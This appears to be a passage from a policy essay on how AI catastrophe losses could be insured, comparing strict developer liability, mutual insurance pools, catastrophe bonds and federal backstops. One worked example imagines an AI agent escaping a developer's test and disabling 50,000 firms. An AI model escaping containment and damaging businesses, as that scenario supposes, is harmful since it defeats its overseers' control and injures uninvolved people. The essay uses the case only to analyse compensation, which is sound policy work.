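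Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes the same kind of liability for AI developers. It would be strict and exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and nobody else would need to insure against the same disaster. It would also be capped to keep premiums affordable. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay, but doubts that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

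The rule would apply only to events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. If the wholesaler's loss were part of such an event, its insurer would avoid most of the legal obstacles to suing a developer, but could no longer sue the contractor that left the VPN unpatched.

### Trout's compulsory cover

Trout later proposed specific terms for the insurance that AI developers should have to buy. Only the few most advanced developers would need it, and it would cover only named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, with a limit of about $2 billion or more. Developers couldn't meet the requirement through a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself, because a company like Google would then be paying itself and no outsider would check its work.

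Trout thinks a broader requirement would do little good. If many companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to learn the risk from claims.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. Probably no one would sell cover beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers don't. The nuclear power industry has both kinds of insurer. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is about a day of Anthropic's revenue.

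A mutual's oversight of its members matters more than the money it provides. The nuclear operators' mutual requires its members to join an industry body that inspects their plants. That body once helped remove a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator. An AI mutual with similar powers could stop a member from running powerful agents on a badly isolated network.

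The comparison is weakest on competition. American utilities mostly served separate regions, so an inspector from another utility didn't put their sales at risk. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Trout relies on their shared reputation and the threat of regulation to bring them together, but that threat would probably have to be serious.

There are also too few developers to spread much risk. Five members paying $200 million a year each would need two years to collect enough for one full claim, before any expenses. If the claim came sooner, the mutual would have to bill its members or rely on reinsurance. Trout's case for compulsory cover therefore depends mainly on whether inspection works.

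The other objection is that insurers lack data. Trout replies that regulators lack it too, and that an insurer can require safeguards without knowing the exact risk. For losses that no private insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government insure developers and charge a fee for each large training run.

In the nuclear program, the government set its fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so the fee gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. The survey would pay people whose answers turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted, a method that rewards honest answers if most others are honest too. A developer's own answers wouldn't count towards its fee. This is a clever way to collect private information,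 but it would also reward experts for a mistake they share.

### Making rivals pay the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a developer at fault pay all the damages it can and that other developers directly cover the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. A formula would set each company's share according to its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

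In the earlier example of a $500 billion attack on the power grid, Anthropic's cash would run out with $369 billion still to pay. A rival responsible for a quarter of that remainder would owe $92 billion. This liability would give developers a strong reason to watch one another, and Friedman expects them to respond with safety agreements, shared research and outside audits. It could also bankrupt companies that had done nothing wrong, so lawmakers would probably have to cap each company's share.

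The usual objection to making rival developers share the loss is moral hazard. Friedman replies that rivals would pay nothing until the developer at fault had nothing left, so its incentives would be no worse than now, when victims bear the excess. This is a good answer, but Friedman worries that bankruptcy could send an important laboratory's staff and technology to a less careful owner. Having rivals pay sooner would avoid that but bring back some of the moral hazard, which Friedman would limit by treating the rivals' money as a loan.

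The formula is a bigger weakness because it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how much a company does but are poor indicators of how carefully it works. A developer that spent $100 million on isolating its test networks would owe the same share as a careless one of the same size. The plan also depends on courts holding the first developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges, and victims of criminals who used a rented model would rarely win such a ruling.

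### Catastrophe bonds for cyber insurers

A catastrophe bond raises money for claims from investors before the disaster. For example, the insurer with 10,000 customers would owe an extra $300 million if a shared flaw struck, which it expects once in 50 years. If it can bear $100 million of that itself, it can set up a separate company that sells investors $200 million of bonds and puts the money in safe assets. Every year the investors receive the interest on those assets plus a payment from the insurer. They get their $200 million back when the bonds mature, unless the flaw strikes first, in which case the money goes to the insurer.

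The investors expect to lose an average of 2% of their $200 million each year, or $4 million. If they want eight percentage points more for taking the risk, the insurer pays 10%, or $20 million a year. In return, it knows the money is already set aside. A reinsurer can charge less because it can use the same capital to back many risks, while the money behind a bond backs only one. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

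In November 2026 the insurer Beazley began selling its fifth cyber catastrophe bond, with a target of at least $200 million, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026). The bond covers Beazley's own losses above a set level, but others have used different triggers. The payout on a $50 million bond that Swiss Re arranged in 2023 depends on the whole insurance industry's losses from a cyber event, and a $13.75 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re pays after a long enough cloud outage.

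These sums are small beside the whole catastrophe bond market, which mostly covers natural disasters and passed $66 billion in November, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026). *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) reports that until early September nobody had sold a cyber bond in the main part of that market in 2026. S&P attributes this to plentiful ordinary reinsurance in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge* (Willard, 2026). That suggests insurers didn't need the bonds, rather than that AI had frightened investors.

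The investment manager Man Group thinks existing cyber catastrophe bonds can withstand the turbulence around Claude Mythos (Willard, 2026). This is good for investors, but it also means insurers shouldn't expect the bonds to help with a steady rise in ordinary claims.

The main objection to catastrophe bonds is basis risk, meaning that the trigger may not match the insurer's real loss. An insurer with a cloud-outage bond would receive nothing if ransomware gangs used a flaw in PHP to attack 2,000 of its customers. A trigger based on the insurer's own losses mostly solves this, but investors then have to wait for claims and trust the insurer's records. The contract also has to define what counts as one event. If gangs used the same flaw for eight months, the insurer and investors could disagree about whether it had caused one large loss or hundreds of small ones.

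### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that developers also sell catastrophe bonds, which would use investors' money to pay for damage from a defined AI catastrophe. They guess that the expected loss is 2% a year and add four to six times that amount for uncertainty, so a developer would pay 10–14% of the bond's value annually. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could cover $350 million to $500 million in damage.

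An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and developers with worse ratings would pay more. At first the difference would hardly matter, since the gap between 10% and 14% on a $100 million bond is $4 million a year. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, perhaps with a legal requirement to take part. At $1 billion per developer, the same gap would be $40 million a year, enough to pay for a good account-monitoring team.

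The bonds would add little for people harmed by the largest companies, which could pay such sums themselves, but would help more if the developer were small and could go bankrupt.

Reti and Weil recognize that each kind of payout trigger has a drawback. Waiting for a court award is accurate but slow. Paying when a measured event occurs, such as a model gaining access to resources above some threshold, is quick, but the payment may not match the damage. They suggest combining the two, so that a technical failure sets the money aside and a court ruling releases it.

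They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. The danger might be greater, but investors could equally stay away because they can't see what happens inside the laboratories. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that someone must still do the expensive work of assessing a developer before its bond can have a sensible price.

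### The debate over a federal cyber backstop

American cyber premiums, including those paid to foreign insurers, came to about $9.46 billion in 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). An attack on the scale of NotPetya could cost more than that. Swiss Re says extreme cyber accumulation by definition exceeds what private companies can carry, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Swiss Re*. Governments can't use that definition to find the private market's limit, and reinsurers such as Swiss Re would gain if taxpayers took the largest losses.

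The United States already has a backstop for terrorism, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), which applies when the Treasury secretary certifies an attack. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums. The government then pays 80% of the rest and insurers pay 20%, up to a total of $100 billion.

The US Treasury confirmed in 2016 that stand-alone cyber policies can qualify for the federal terrorism insurance backstop. But the backstop covers only attacks meant to coerce the public or influence the government, which rules out most ransomware gangs. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism under the program.

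In 2022 Congress's auditors recommended that the government assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks need a federal insurance response. The question was still open in July 2026, when *Antares backs new affirmative cyber war cover for US critical infrastructure operators* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the Treasury was reconsidering whether the federal terrorism insurance program could handle catastrophic state-backed cyberattacks. In September a committee voted unanimously to renew the program. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal but listed cyber among the program's unresolved issues, according to *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business* (Recamara, 2026).

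Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS proposes a backstop for AI disasters, modelled on the one for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay first, then an industry-funded pool, then the government. Drawing on a report by Trout and colleagues, the paper mentions about $500 million for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. Congress would prepare the law now but wait for data on AI incidents before committing money. The law would have to specify which model failures count, how large the loss must be and who certifies it, so that courts don't spend years deciding whether the backstop applies, as they did with the war exclusion in Merck's insurance.

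A government backstop can change insurers' behavior even if it never pays out. An insurer that expects the government to cover a mass failure has less reason to limit how many of its customers depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program has created this kind of moral hazard. Allen is therefore too optimistic in arguing that the backstop would never pay and would cost nothing if private insurers cope on their own.

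Trout replies that the government can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, so the moral hazard already exists. A written promise at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as security standards or a fee. The nuclear program has made the government a small profit. This is a good argument for a backstop that pays only above a high loss threshold and charges for the promise, but the terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance.

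### One $10 billion event under two designs

In a hypothetical disaster, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and disables 50,000 American firms. Each firm loses $200,000, for a total of $10 billion. Cyber insurers cover $3 billion, or 30%, the same share that insurers paid after NotPetya.

The first design uses the nuclear layers, with the developer strictly liable for everything. The developer's own insurers pay $500 million, and the industry pool pays the remaining $9.5 billion. The cyber insurers pay their customers at once and recover the money later.

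The second applies the terrorism program's formula to cyber insurance and drops the requirement that the attackers be terrorists. Insurers first pay losses equal to 20% of their $9.46 billion in premiums, about $1.9 billion. That leaves $1.1 billion of insured losses, of which the government pays 80%.

| Who pays in the end | Nuclear-style layers | Terrorism-style backstop |
|---|---|---|
| Victims, for uninsured losses | $0 | $7.0 billion |
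| Cyber insurers | $0 | $2.1 billion |
| The developer's liability insurers | $0.5 billion | $0 |
| AI developers, through the pool | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| Government | $0 | $0.9 billion |

The terrorism formula helps insurers but not uninsured firms. Most small firms have no cyber insurance, so a backstop for insurers would help them only if it made cover cheap enough for them to buy. The real program would do even less, because it counts premiums from most kinds of business insurance, which would make the insurers' share of losses much larger.

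Layers of cover like those for nuclear accidents would compensate every victim, but five AI developers would owe an average of $1.9 billion each, compared with $100 million each if 95 reactor operators shared the same bill. The largest AI companies could afford $1.9 billion, but a single accident at a rival might put a small developer out of business.

The result also depends on how the attack happened. If criminals had used a rented model to exploit a flaw in common software, the model would have worked as designed, so Allen's backstop might not count the attack as a model failure, depending on how Congress wrote the definition. The existing terrorism program wouldn't pay either if the criminals only wanted money. Mass ransomware, one of the likelier ways for AI to cause a very large cyber loss, could therefore be covered by neither program.

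### Have insurers priced rare disasters or only capped them?

Every design needs somebody to estimate the cost of an event that has rarely or never happened. Nuclear insurers did this well, judging by their estimate of accident rates. They also adjust each site's price to reflect their engineers' ratings, which agree fairly well with regulators' reports. But Trout notes that after inflation they offer little more cover per site than in 1957. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost them about $71 million. They have priced the risk up to the cap, and no American accident has been costly enough to test anyone's price for losses above it.

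Before September 2001, insurers included terrorism cover in ordinary business policies at no charge. They then lost $32.5 billion in a day. Chicago's O'Hare Airport afterwards paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Others couldn't buy it, and because many loans required it, airlines stopped flying and builders halted large projects. Trout and colleagues fear the same could happen after an AI catastrophe. That risk is the best reason to design a backstop early, even for people who dislike subsidies.

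Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had long modelled epidemics. Business-interruption insurers took heavy losses, and some that thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Trout concludes that insurers can price rare disasters they have anticipated but fail with those they haven't. By that test, a mass cyberattack should be insurable, since insurers have worried about one for years.

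Trout also counts cyber insurance as a success, citing American insurers' loss ratio of only 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya. That is weak evidence, because NotPetya's cost fell mostly on property policies.

Nuclear insurers could also check their estimates against experience. If serious accidents happened once per 400 reactor-years, as the insurers estimated, a hundred reactors would have only an 8% chance of running for ten years without one. Under the government's estimate, the chance would be 95%. Five AI developers would provide far less evidence. If each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 60% chance of ten years without one. If the yearly chance were 0.2%, that would rise to about 90%. An insurer could therefore charge a fifth of the right price for a decade without being able to tell.
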